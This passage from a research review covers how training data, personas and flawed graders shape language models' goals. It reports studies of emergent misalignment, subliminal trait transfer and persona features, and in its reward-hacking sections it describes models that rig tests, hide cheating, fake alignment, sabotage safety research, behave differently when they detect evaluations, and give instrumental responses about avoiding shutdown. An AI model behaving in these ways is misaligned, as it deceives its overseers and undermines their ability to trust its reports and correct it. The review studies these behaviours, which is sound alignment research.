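When filtered data makes up less than about 37% of the training mix, the original data almost cancels the filter's effect, but above that share the rare behaviour increases sharply. A stronger preference for the behaviour lowers this threshold. A checker that rejects everything except rigged code removes the threshold, so even a mix with 25% filtered data leads the model to produce rigged code about 25% of the time.

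*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) reports the same opposing effects of selection and real data in experiments with small images. A model retrained on preferred images produced more and more aeroplanes, the most preferred of ten classes. Adding real images moved the mixture back towards the original, but a small number of them was not enough when an adversary had tampered with the selection.

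These calculations treat people's preferences as fixed. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) analyses preferences that change along with the model, and finds that they can drift too. If reviewers get used to a model's style and start to prefer it, the filter will reinforce whatever the model already does. Human judgment is therefore a less reliable safeguard against drift than a store of text written before the loop began.

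### Traits carried by numbers

A filter can only select for what it measures, and model-written data may carry more than that. Cloud and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Subliminal Learning*. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the method and repeat it:

1. Researchers instruct a model, the teacher, to love cats.
2. The teacher continues sequences of three-digit numbers.
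3. A filter discards every continuation that contains anything except numbers and separators.
4. A second model, the student, trains to imitate what remains, without seeing the instruction about cats.
5. The researchers ask the student for its favourite animal.

The student names cats more often than before and sometimes writes like a cat enthusiast ("Purrfect!"). Cloud and colleagues reported that this effect did not occur when the teacher and student came from different base models. This suggests the numbers carry a pattern specific to one network, which shifts the student's weights towards the teacher's, rather than a hidden message that any reader could decode. Nief and colleagues did not test different base models in their experiments.

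Nief and colleagues show how fragile the effect is. They trained students with LoRA and varied the rank, or thickness, of the matrices it adds. A Qwen model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training. After training on numbers from a teacher model that favored wolves, it did so in 1% of answers at rank 2, 50% at rank 32 and 10% at rank 512. When they trained all the weights instead, the effect disappeared.

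The wording around the question mattered as much. All those students were trained and tested with Qwen's standard opening instruction, which begins by telling the model that it is Qwen. At rank 32, removing that instruction during testing reduced the figure from 50% to 13%. Most of the effect came from what the trained matrices did at the word "Qwen", so the students' preference for wolves was far from being a goal.

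"Artifact" is still slightly too strong a word for the result, because many developers use LoRA and the effect was most reliable in OpenAI's models. OpenAI doesn't disclose its fine-tuning method, and Nief and colleagues could not examine those models. The safest conclusion is that inspecting the content of model-written data can miss an inherited trait, but such traits do not spread easily through every kind of training. In distillation on ordinary tasks, as with DeepSeek-V4, traits can also pass to the student through the visible content of the data.

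### Traits over repeated rounds

A trait that a model weakly inherits from model-written data would matter more if it grew stronger with each generation. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) tested whether this happens. (An operation is idempotent if repeating it changes nothing further.) They gave models one of seven traits, including sycophancy, superstition about luck, contempt for humanity and a tendency to give harmful advice. Each model then generated training data for the next, and GPT-4o-mini scored the trait's strength out of 100. The researchers counted a run as growth if, in the fourth round or later, the score was at least 15 points higher than the first trained model's.

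When each new model started from the same original and imitated its predecessor's answers, the traits mostly persisted or faded. With enough data, one persisted for at least 20 rounds without growing. Traits rarely grew, and small changes to the setup could stop the growth. A superstitious model became more superstitious when its initial training set had 24 examples, but with 26 the trait almost vanished by round six. The researchers repeated the 24-example run ten times with new random seeds, and the trait did not grow in any of them.

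Other runs trained base models on documents instead of conversations, which is closer to pretraining. A trait grew in only 12 of these 270 runs. When a trait grew with either kind of data, the text usually became incoherent. For example, the most superstitious model eventually wrote almost only lucky emojis.

Roe and colleagues got a different result with direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of a preferred answer relative to a rejected one without a separate reward model. The preferred answers came from the latest model and the rejected ones from the original, and each round continued training the same weights. Traits grew under a wide range of settings, and some became extreme while the answers stayed fairly coherent, though the sentences got shorter. When each round started from the original model instead, the growth mostly stopped.

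The two results fit the mathematics of filtering. Plain imitation copies a trait with some loss, while a consistent preference pushes the trait in the same direction every time. But the researchers built that preference into the experiment by always favouring the newer model, and did not show that real users or graders would do the same. Sycophancy is a plausible case. Users often like to hear that they are right, so a company that keeps updating one model on their ratings could turn a mild tendency to please into a strong one.

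The experiments were also small, with single-turn prompts, only 12 test questions per trait and models from two families. The results might differ for pretraining on trillions of tokens.

### Human aims in model-written text

Training on model-written text can still serve aims that people chose. People designed every filter in these experiments, even those that selected something they would not have wanted. The same selection effect strengthens honesty when a developer discards rigged solutions and keeps honest reports of faulty tests. This works only as well as the developer can detect rigged solutions, because one that looks honest passes the filter and becomes more common.

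Developers can also choose what a model writes about, instead of only selecting from what it produces. Roe and colleagues gave base models harmful traits by training them on documents that another model had written to display those traits. Documents about AI systems that behave well could strengthen good conduct in the same way. This would reduce the share of human-written text in a model's training data while moving the model's goals closer to those its developers intended.

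## Evidence that assistants draw their goals from human characters

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that when a model reads about well-behaved AI systems, it learns about other machines and also about a character it will later play. During pretraining, a network learns to simulate many such characters, which they call personas, including real people, fictional characters and AI systems. Later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, whose traits largely determine how the finished product behaves.

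Marks and colleagues credit this idea to Andreas (2022), the pseudonymous writers janus (2022) and nostalgebraist (2025), Hubinger and colleagues (2023), Shanahan and colleagues (2023) and Byrnes (2024). Byrnes, though, expects it to fit models less well as more of their ability comes from rewards.

The persona selection model also has a more exact form. Let P(c) be the probability that the Assistant is character c, and let P(y | x, c) be the probability that this character would respond to x with y. Training on that response changes the probability of the character to

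P(c | x, y) = P(c) · P(y | x, c) / Z

where Z again makes the probabilities add up to 1. Korbak and colleagues applied Bayes' rule to whole texts. Here the hypotheses are characters, so training on one kind of task can change behaviour on all the others. The result is still a spread of possible characters, and a conversation can shift it further. Marks and colleagues don't claim that the Assistant's traits explain everything an AI assistant does, or that later training teaches no new skills.

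### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect called emergent misalignment (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect did not appear when the training code was secure, or when it was insecure but presented as educational.

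An example with invented numbers shows how the persona selection model explains both results. Suppose a conscientious programmer adds a security flaw unasked in 1% of programs, a careless one in 30% and a malicious one in 90%. The model begins almost certain that the Assistant is conscientious, and then trains on flawed programs:

| Character | Before training | After one flawed program | After three | After three that the user asked for |
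|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conscientious | 98.9% | 71.7% | 0.1% | 98.9% |
| Careless | 1.0% | 21.8% | 27.0% | 1.0% |
| Malicious | 0.1% | 6.5% | 72.9% | 0.1% |

One flawed program is better explained by carelessness than by malice, but as flawed examples accumulate, the malicious character becomes the most likely source because it adds flaws most reliably. In the last column, all three characters are equally likely to write flawed code because the user requested it, so the examples don't distinguish them. Developers can use this to prevent emergent misalignment by rewording the training prompts to ask for the bad behaviour, a method called inoculation prompting. Marks and colleagues compare it to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches acting, whereas praising real bullying teaches bullying.

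Traits other than malice also spread in this way. Betley and colleagues trained a model to use archaic names for birds, and it then claimed that the United States has 38 states, which was true in the late nineteenth century. Old bird names and old geography have little in common except that the same kind of person would use both.

Wang and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, repeated the experiment with bad advice in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. They tested each model on 44 questions and counted answers that showed malicious intent or promoted illegal or unethical acts. Models became misaligned when trained on wrong advice, but not when trained on correct advice. When a user needed money quickly, a model trained on bad advice about cars suggested robbing a bank. When the training data mixed good and bad examples, misalignment appeared with 25% of the health advice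 wrong, but only with 75% of the code insecure.

The effect was also easy to reverse. After training on about 120 examples of secure code, the original insecure-code model gave misaligned answers only 0.1% of the time. This fits better with the model switching characters than with training slowly building a new motive. It also suggests that "goal" may be too strong a word for what the model acquired, especially since the researchers measured only its answers to questions and did not test whether it would pursue harm when its first method failed.

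In the experiment most relevant to outcome training, Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning on o3-mini, a reasoning model. The grader was designed to reward inaccurate answers, whereas in the experiments where misalignment follows reward hacking, the designers did not want the behaviour that earned the reward. Misalignment increased as training went on. The original o3-mini often reminded itself in its reasoning that it was ChatGPT, while the trained versions sometimes mentioned a "bad boy" persona instead. The reward was only a score, with no description of a villain, so they infer that the training probably drew on something the model could already represent. By the earlier count, even a few dozen bits can select a very rare behaviour.

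### Villains inside the network

Wang and colleagues looked for these characters inside GPT-4o using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into features, many of which respond to a recognisable kind of text. Their autoencoder had 2.1 million features. They picked the 1,000 whose activity had risen most after training on bad advice, then strengthened or weakened each one, a technique called steering.

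The most influential feature responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text. Wang and colleagues named it the "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o answer like a comic-book villain, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Steering changes behaviour, so it is better evidence than the probes used on AlphaZero. The feature also became more active when just 5% of the training data was bad, before the model's answers to any of the 44 questions showed a problem.

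Several of the other influential features respond to sarcasm. Different sets of bad advice produced different patterns of misbehaviour, and none matched the effect of any single feature. Training therefore seems to blend characters, which allows more variety than picking one from a fixed set.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked for the origin of persona features in four open-weight models. Steering a single feature could make an aligned model give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. They then searched a million web documents from an open pretraining collection for text linked to the features that mattered for misalignment, and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

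Persona vectors are a simpler tool for the same purpose. Researchers average a model's internal activity over responses that show a trait, then subtract the average over responses that don't (Lambert, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025). Adding the difference, which is the persona vector, to the model's activity strengthens the trait, and subtracting it weakens the trait. Marks and colleagues report that Chen and colleagues (2025) found such vectors for evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up. The same vectors were active whether a trait came from an instruction or from training, which suggests that training can act like a permanent instruction to play a certain character.

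Features inherited from pretraining may be easier to interpret than features that later training creates. If so, researchers will keep finding inherited features because their tools can interpret them. Marks and colleagues acknowledge this problem, which they call a streetlight effect. They also cite Minder and colleagues, who found that under 1% of features were specific to the model after later training. Many of these concern refusals or the format of the dialogue. The low figure is reassuring only if the method can detect unfamiliar features as easily as familiar ones.

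### The Assistant axis

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied a much larger set of characters. They instructed three models (from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families) to play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and collected 1,200 answers for each role. Then they averaged each model's internal activity for each role and looked for the directions in which the roles differed most.

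The main direction was nearly the same in all three models, running from professional roles such as reviewer and consultant to bards, ghosts and tricksters. The models' default character was almost at the professional end. Lu and colleagues defined the "Assistant axis" as the difference between the default character's activity and the average activity for the other roles.

To test whether this axis exists before a model is trained to be the Assistant, the researchers took it from the finished versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and used it to steer the base models. Given the opening words "My job is to", the steered base models more often described therapists and consultants and less often religious callings. The axis was therefore already associated with helpful people in the base models, and became associated with being an AI during later training.

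Lu and colleagues conclude that later training "only loosely tethers" a model to the Assistant. The models stayed in character during long conversations about coding, but drifted away when a simulated user was emotionally distressed or pressed them about their own nature. Prompts that assigned a harmful persona produced harmful answers 65–89% of the time, versus 0.5–4.5% for the same requests without one. When the researchers kept the models' activity on the axis from falling below a typical value, harmful answers fell by nearly 60% with no loss on tests of ability.

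Two characters can be about equally far from the Assistant and still want different things. Angels and demons are one such pair, but a model playing a demon answered more harmful requests than one playing an angel. A developer who knows only that a model has left its usual role still has to find out which role it has taken on.

### What models read about AI

If the Assistant is an AI character, text about AI should influence it even without examples of how to respond. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested this by pretraining models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. The researchers removed most discussion of AI from one model's data. For two others, they added model-written documents, about 1% of the total, about AI systems in high-stakes situations. The AI systems behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

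They then told each base model that it was an AI assistant and gave it scenarios with two possible actions. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action. The added documents covered situations like those in the first set of scenarios but not those in the second.

| Pretraining data | Scenarios covered by the documents | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
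| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The drop from 40% to 6% is the most impressive result, because the model had not read documents written for those scenarios. Both models then received further training by imitation and on preferences. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model that had read about well-behaved AI chose the misaligned action 9% of the time on the first set, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary data.

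The documents about badly behaved AI had no effect on the second set of scenarios, and after further training the model trained on them was less misaligned than the one with ordinary data. One explanation Tice and colleagues offer is that clear examples of bad behaviour make that behaviour easier for later training to remove. Marks and colleagues cite the study as showing that descriptions of malign AI lead to a more malign assistant, which is true of some versions in which Tice and colleagues added the documents late in pretraining, but not of their main experiment.

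Choosing between two written options is also very different from pursuing a goal. Tice and colleagues trained each model only once. They did not use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, so they cannot say whether the benefit would last after such training. Their documents also did not protect a model from emergent misalignment.

### Goals that text makes available

When researchers started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with the words "I should be careful not to reveal my secret goal of", the model continued with "making paperclips". Marks and colleagues think it extremely implausible that any part of Claude's training rewarded this goal. Paperclips are a stock example in writing about AI takeover, so the model probably chose a secret that an AI in such a story would have. The researchers' words already implied a secret goal, and nothing suggests that Claude acts on this one. But the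 example shows that the goals a model can draw on include ones people have imagined for machines.

If training selects among learned characters, all teams that start from the same base model select from the same set of characters. A team with faulty tests may get the character of a programmer who games tests, since human text contains many such programmers. Training can still produce bad goals, but Marks and colleagues expect dangerous behaviour to have familiar causes, such as ambition, paranoia or resentment.

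Like the KL formula, this makes odd goals unlikely but doesn't exclude any that a model can put into writing. A character who wants only to count grains of sand would have to do better in training than the ordinary characters competing with him, and few graders would favour him. But a developer who wanted such an assistant could write thousands of training documents about one. Anthropic's *persona selection model*, a summary for general readers, however, calls human-like behaviour the default and says that the company wouldn't know how to train an assistant without it. If that is right, practical orthogonality fails for current methods, at least for minds that differ from people in more than their final goal.

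### Will more training weaken the hold of these characters?

Marks and colleagues acknowledge that AlphaZero learned to pursue a goal without any characters to draw on, but they give two reasons to expect language models to keep using the characters they have.

Later training may mostly draw out what a model already has. Pass@k experiments partly support this. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that adjusting just 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters could achieve up to half the improvement of full fine-tuning, and adjusting thousands to tens of thousands could achieve 95% of it. As counterevidence, Marks and colleagues cite Donoway and colleagues (2025), who fine-tuned small models on difficult chess puzzles and found that they seemed to learn the skill from scratch. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) proposes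 a way to distinguish teaching a new skill from drawing out an existing one, by measuring how much generalisable information a model absorbs from its training data. Teaching a new skill should take many more bits.

The chess result weakens this reason but does not refute the persona selection model, which allows the Assistant to learn new skills. For example, no character in the pretraining text knew the exact syntax Claude uses to operate tools. Training can add this syntax to what the Assistant knows without changing the Assistant's motives.

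The other reason is that reusing a character is the simplest way to do well in training. A network that can simulate thousands of people pursuing their aims already has flexible machinery for pursuing aims. Almost all of an assistant's later training consists of conversations in which a knowledgeable and helpful person would do well. Marks and colleagues compare this reuse to evolution, which adapted the same forelimb bones into arms, wings and flippers.

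They expect the first reason to weaken as developers scale up later training, because a longer run gives more opportunity to build something new. They are less sure about the second, which might fail if developers train models on work that no human character could do, such as interpreting raw genomic data or running hundreds of factories at once. But pretraining text now includes conversations with earlier assistants, so each generation also has a more detailed AI character to reuse.

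Developers greatly expanded later training in 2025, but Marks and colleagues say they did not find the persona selection model becoming a worse guide to how assistants behave. They call this an intuitive judgement and give no before-and-after measurements. It is still some evidence, because people who work with these models every day would probably have noticed a sudden change. They would be less likely to notice a gradual change in motives that rarely affected conversation.

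### Aims that do not belong to the Assistant

One experiment did find an effect outside the Assistant's own words. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user says a coin toss will decide Claude's task. Heads means a probability problem, which Claude likes, and tails means a request to help poison a city's water, which it dislikes. The message breaks off just before the result, so the model has to continue as the user. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. The preference appeared across 50 versions that varied the tasks and which side of the coin led to each one. The base model usually gave each side a probability of about 50%.

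A pure predictor of text would have no reason to favour heads, so later training must have changed more than how the Assistant speaks. The outcome it favours is the one the Assistant would want, however, which makes this poor evidence of a separate, alien goal. Marks and colleagues set out several views of where an AI assistant's aims could come from:

| View | Aims besides the Assistant's |
|---|---|
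| Operating system | None. The network runs the character as a computer runs a program. |
| Router | A simple mechanism switches between characters in a way that serves some trained aim. |
| Shoggoth (a tentacled monster from horror fiction) | The network has aims of its own, perhaps alien ones, and wears the Assistant as a mask. |
| Actor | Another human-like character plays the Assistant and may distort the part. |
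| Author or narrative | The story has a direction, such as the slow corruption of a helpful AI. |

On the operating system view, the Assistant's preferences influence everything the network writes, including the user's lines, while on the shoggoth view, the network has adopted those preferences as its own. The coin toss is consistent with both views. As evidence against the shoggoth view, Marks and colleagues observe that post-trained models mostly write like base models outside the dialogue format. For example, when Claude Opus 4.6 was given a request for a poem about cats without that format, it treated the request as a fragment of a data file and completed the file.

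The router view bears most directly on outcome training. Suppose a developer trains a model to answer knowledgeably but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to play a liar, or it could learn to play Alice, who is up to date, and switch to Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020, whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case the model misleads its users although neither character lies, and a search for dishonest characters inside the network would find none.

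Marks and colleagues expect a router's aim to be predictable from its training and to generalise poorly to unfamiliar situations. For a model trained on rewards, the obvious aim is a high score. A coding assistant could play a meticulous engineer when a person reads its code and a corner-cutter when only a test program checks it. Both characters would come from human text, but neither would have the aim that the router uses to choose between them.

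## Experiments that rewarded models for exploiting flawed graders

A flawed grader rewards behavior that a model's developers don't want, which makes it useful for studying the goals that reward training produces. In ordinary training, developers rarely know in advance which graders are flawed, so researchers at Anthropic have twice trained models on graders they knew a model could exploit. The 2025 model behaved badly in many situations unrelated to grading, while the 2026 model pursued high scores and otherwise behaved well.

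### Malice that spread beyond coding

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues started with a pretrained model and told it about ways to cheat on programming tasks, either through extra training documents or through its instructions. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on coding tasks that Anthropic had used in developing Claude, choosing ones where the cheats worked.

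Giving the model documents that described the cheats made it much more likely to try them. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at each task. If it rigs the test in 1 of every 10,000 attempts, fewer than 1 in 1,000 groups of eight will include a rigged test. If the documents raise that rate to 1 in 100, about 8% of groups will.

In their main runs, MacDiarmid and colleagues also kept only tasks that the model found difficult to solve honestly. The model learned to cheat without this selection too, but more slowly. GRPO's formula shows why the selection would speed up the learning. If a rigged attempt is the only one of eight to pass, its advantage is √7, or about 2.65. Its advantage falls to √(3/5), or about 0.77, when four of the other attempts solve the task honestly.

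According to IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'*, every measure of misalignment rose sharply when the model learned to cheat. The researchers tested it with simple questions, agent scenarios and realistic programming work. It pretended to share its developers' aims, cooperated with malicious users and tried to undermine safety research, although nobody had trained it to deceive or sabotage. Safety training on ordinary conversations made it behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent, which a developer who tested it only by chatting would have missed.

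In Betley and colleagues' experiment, people chose the insecure code that the model was trained on. The model in MacDiarmid and colleagues' experiment instead wrote its own attempts, and the graders rewarded the ones that cheated, as would happen in any training run whose graders had an unnoticed flaw.

The researchers then repeated the training but described the cheating as acceptable, a technique called inoculation prompting. The model still learned to cheat, but the blatant misalignment almost disappeared, so reward for cheating was not enough to produce the malice. This fits the persona selection model, according to which using a permitted shortcut is not evidence of bad character. The result is harder to explain if the model became malicious because malice raised its score, since malice would have raised it just as much when cheating was permitted.

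Other researchers have had mixed results with similar experiments. At the UK AI Security Institute, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) followed up the work without Anthropic's training environments and found some emergent misalignment, which they report in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. A forum post, *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, describes a model that learned to cheat in certain contexts and sometimes found new cheats in unfamiliar ones. The model pursued success or reward where that was fairly easy, but its character did not get worse in other ways.

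### A model that pursued the score

Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026 describes the later experiment. The researchers took a snapshot of Claude Opus 4.8 from early in its reinforcement learning and trained it on a large and varied set of real exploits. They call the resulting model Hacker-Opus.

Anthropic describes Hacker-Opus as a "reward-on-the-episode seeker", a term from Carlsmith (2023). It takes whatever action it believes will earn a high reward in the current episode, even if that action is harmful, deceptive or clearly against the wishes of its user or developer. It appears aligned when nothing suggests a reward or a grader, and when good behaviour would earn the reward.

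Of the three coding assistants, Hacker-Opus most resembles the one that seeks approval. The ImpossibleCode test distinguishes it from an assistant that only wants tests to pass. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) quotes Anthropic's finding that Hacker-Opus cheated more on this test than the model it came from. When the researchers presented the same tasks as an evaluation of reward hacking, Hacker-Opus cheated much less, often reasoning that not cheating was the desired behaviour in the evaluation. The new description did not significantly change how much the original model cheated.

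A simple habit of rigging tests would not explain this, since the tests were equally easy to rig under either description. Hacker-Opus also used exploits it had not encountered in training, and it often tried to hide its cheating when a check was likely. It changed its methods to suit the grader while pursuing the same outcome, which fits the definition of a goal better than anything MacDiarmid's model is known to have done. However, thezvi notes that Hacker-Opus sometimes declined to cheat for no apparent reason.

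Anthropic found no sign that Hacker-Opus pursued reward beyond the current episode. A model that did might accept a low score now to avoid being retrained, or try to gain influence over later graders. Training does not directly reinforce such plans, because the reward for an episode strengthens only what happened in that episode. When Anthropic used Hacker-Opus to monitor for reward hacking, it did not cover for copies of itself. This also fits an aim limited to the episode, since a monitor is rewarded for catching cheating.

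Hacker-Opus also seemed unaware of its tendency to cheat, so asking a model whether it seeks high scores is a poor way to find out. Alignment tests can also miss this goal, because a model that seeks high scores and recognises the test will give the answers it thinks the testers want. Hacker-Opus was unusually likely to think about graders and evaluations, so its good results are less reassuring than the same results from an ordinary model. But it did cheat in many of the researchers' tests, so it was not hiding everything. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tries to avoid the problem by changing a model's beliefs about what its grader rewards.

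### Why the two models turned out differently

| | MacDiarmid's model | Hacker-Opus |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | A pretrained model | A snapshot of Claude Opus 4.8, partway through reinforcement learning |
| Exploits | Cheats on programming tasks, described to the model beforehand | A large, varied set from real training |
| Behaviour when it could exploit a grader | Cheated | Usually cheated, and often hid it |
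| Behaviour elsewhere | Deception and sabotage | Apparently aligned |

The documents may have contributed to the malice in MacDiarmid's model. The forum post's model, which had only reinforcement learning, developed no broad malice. In preliminary experiments, Hu, Wright and colleagues' *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* found that documents that only discussed Claude's tendency to cheat could increase or decrease a model's cheating. A model can therefore learn from such documents what kind of AI it is, as well as how to cheat. However, MacDiarmid and colleagues also supplied the information through instructions, so documents are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

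The model's starting point may also matter. A pretrained model can continue text as almost any character, while the Opus snapshot probably already acted consistently as a well-behaved assistant. In terms of the persona selection model, it started with a much lower probability of being a villain. But earlier assistant training does not always prevent emergent misalignment. Wang and colleagues induced it in o3-mini, a finished reasoning model, by rewarding bad answers.

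The variety of the exploits could also explain the contrast. Suppose a malicious programmer exploits 90% of flawed coding tests but only 30% of flawed graders in other subjects, where he knows less. Another character studies graders closely and exploits 90% of flawed ones in every subject, but is a thousand times less likely at the start. Exploits of coding tests don't change the odds between the two characters, because both exploit those tests equally often. Each exploit in another subject triples the odds in favour of the one who studies graders. Seven of these multiply the odds by 2,187, which makes that character the more likely one. The numbers are invented, but they show how varied exploits could favour an interest in graders over malice, even though every exploit is dishonest.

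Some researchers on LessWrong suggest that a model may give itself permission to use an exploit by reasoning that the grader wants it to. It could then use the exploit and still regard itself as a good assistant. Its reasoning would have the same effect as MacDiarmid's instructions, which might explain why Hacker-Opus thinks about graders so much and shows so little malice. Others suspect that Hacker-Opus has no single concern with graders, and that training has taught it to play different characters in different situations. The ImpossibleCode result is evidence against a very simple version of this idea, in which any coding test makes the model cheat, but it doesn't rule out a version in which the task description determines which character the model plays. One proposed experiment would reward a model for using very simple language whenever a user mentions a giraffe, then ask it what the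 grader wants. A model that tracks what the grader rewards should be able to answer correctly.

The experiments differed in too many ways to choose confidently between these explanations. The models differed in ability, for example, and a more capable model may be better at working out exactly what earns the reward. Researchers could instead take a single model snapshot and change one thing at a time, such as whether the model is given the documents first or how varied the exploits are.

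### Rewarding good conduct

If rewards for bad behaviour in one subject can make a model worse in others, rewards for good behaviour might make it better. OpenAI tested this in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, by Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues. The researchers had a language model write realistic conversations in twelve fields, including health, law and engineering. Each conversation tested one of fifteen traits, such as truthfulness, fairness or openness to correction, and came with written criteria for a good reply. In one, a user can't find a medical study that the assistant cited earlier, and the criteria reward the assistant for withdrawing the claim and not inventing another source.

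The researchers used these conversations for 5% of a model's reinforcement learning and ordinary tasks for the other 95%. They compared this model with one that received the same amount of training on ordinary tasks alone.

| Training | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All twelve fields | New conversations testing the same traits | Score rose from 0.406 to 0.607 |
| All twelve fields | 53 independently designed evaluations | Better on 44 (30 significantly), significantly worse on 3 |
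| Health only | Evaluations outside health | Improved on 17 |
| Everything except health and science | Ten evaluations of physical and mental health | Improved across them |

The health-only model is the clearest counterpart to emergent misalignment, because it cheated less on coding tasks and was less deceptive even though it received no rewards for good conduct in programming. The model trained in all twelve fields gained an average of 9.1 percentage points on the 53 evaluations, a wide effect from a small share of the training. The size of this effect can't be compared with the one MacDiarmid and colleagues found, because the two teams used different models and tests.

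The training also gave some protection against later damage. When Jagadeesh and colleagues trained both models to give inaccurate or unsafe medical answers, the model previously rewarded for good conduct kept higher scores on alignment tests. It was also harder to push into bad behaviour with hostile prompts. The researchers say they have not yet isolated the causes.

Jagadeesh and colleagues also looked for a common tendency behind good behaviour by comparing scores across many OpenAI models. The average correlation between pairs of alignment evaluations was 0.107, where 1 means they rank the models identically. A single underlying factor explained 28% of the variation, compared with 15–21% expected by chance. So there is some shared tendency, but a model's honesty on one test is a weak guide to its behaviour on the next. These results fit the view that a model has a blend of many traits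 better than the view that its character is simply good or bad.

These improvements could also be evidence of reward-seeking. A model could learn that graders reward honesty, and then do better on anything that resembles an honesty test. The reduction in cheating on code is better evidence of a changed motive, because a rigged solution would have passed the tests. Even there, a model might recognise that it is being tested for reward hacking, as Hacker-Opus did. To distinguish a changed motive from reward-seeking, researchers would have to reward the model for good conduct in training and then test it in a setting where it believes the grader rewards something else.

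### Power and self-preservation under ordinary rewards

Even without a flawed grader, training on outcomes could also encourage instrumental goals, which help achieve almost any other goal. Examples include staying switched on, acquiring resources and avoiding oversight. An assistant that wants only to produce working software has a reason to stay switched on, because it can't produce any after being shut down. He and colleagues (2025) asked whether language models trained by reinforcement learning pursue such goals more than other models. Comparing finished models is a weak test of this, because they usually also differ in size, data and safety training.

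Following one model through its training is more informative. In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) did this with OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open reasoning model. They gave sixteen saved versions of the model 76 tasks covering six kinds of behaviour, including avoiding shutdown, making copies of itself and pretending to be aligned. GPT-4o scored each response from 0 to 1, and the researchers counted responses that scored at least 0.5 as instrumental.

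| Stage of training | Instrumental responses out of 76 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| After supervised fine-tuning | 19 | 25% |
| After preference training (DPO) | 29 | 38% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 50 | 29 | 38% |
| Step 200 | 35 | 46% |
| Step 800 | 17 | 22% |
| Final model | 9 | 12% |

Alparslan and colleagues describe an early rise during reinforcement learning followed by a fall, but the evidence is much better for the fall than for the rise. Most of the rise had happened during preference training, before the model earned any reward from an automatic check. The peak at step 200 could easily be chance, because it was only six responses above the total after preference training, and the versions just before and after it were between 34% and 38%.

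Compared with the version after supervised fine-tuning, the final model began giving instrumental responses on 3 tasks and stopped on 13. If the two versions did not really differ, a split at least this uneven would occur about 2% of the time. The number of instrumental responses also fell, from 27 to 17, in a larger version of the model with 32 billion parameters. To check whether the harmful wording of some tasks explained the pattern, the researchers removed its effect, and the gap between the first and final versions did not change.

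The measurements are less reliable. A second judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, agreed with GPT-4o on 88% of the final model's responses but on only 55% at step 200, which is little better than chance. The researchers also cut off every response at 1,024 tokens. Reasoning models often need more than that, so if training made OLMo's reasoning longer, some later responses may have been cut off before any instrumental content appeared.

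Writing about shutdown is also different from trying to avoid it. Still, if outcome training naturally encouraged instrumental goals, we would expect a rise over the whole run, and the opposite happened with this model. Alparslan and colleagues suggest that rewards for particular mathematics and coding problems may narrow a model's behaviour towards solving those problems instead of encouraging open-ended plans. If so, the result may not apply to agents that work for days and benefit from keeping their access to money or computers.

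### What an induced goal proves

Two experiments show that reward training can produce a language model that pursues a high score in the current episode, and one that deceives and sabotages in many settings. These results give practical orthogonality some support, and they are stronger evidence than a thought experiment such as Armstrong's employer and employee. But neither experiment produced a goal that people hadn't already described, because human writing includes both saboteurs and students who care only about their marks.

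These experiments don't establish how often ordinary training produces such goals. MacDiarmid and colleagues told their model how to cheat and chose tasks on which cheating worked, and Anthropic gave Hacker-Opus many exploits at once. In ordinary training, developers normally repair a faulty grader when they notice it, and honest work earns the reward on most tasks. But both experiments used tasks or exploits from real training, and long runs give a model many chances to find faults. If 1% of tasks have a flaw and the model exploits it in 1% of its attempts at those tasks, a run as long as R1-Zero's would reward cheating about 530 times. Nobody knows whether a few hundred rewarded exploits among millions of honest successes would change a model's goal.

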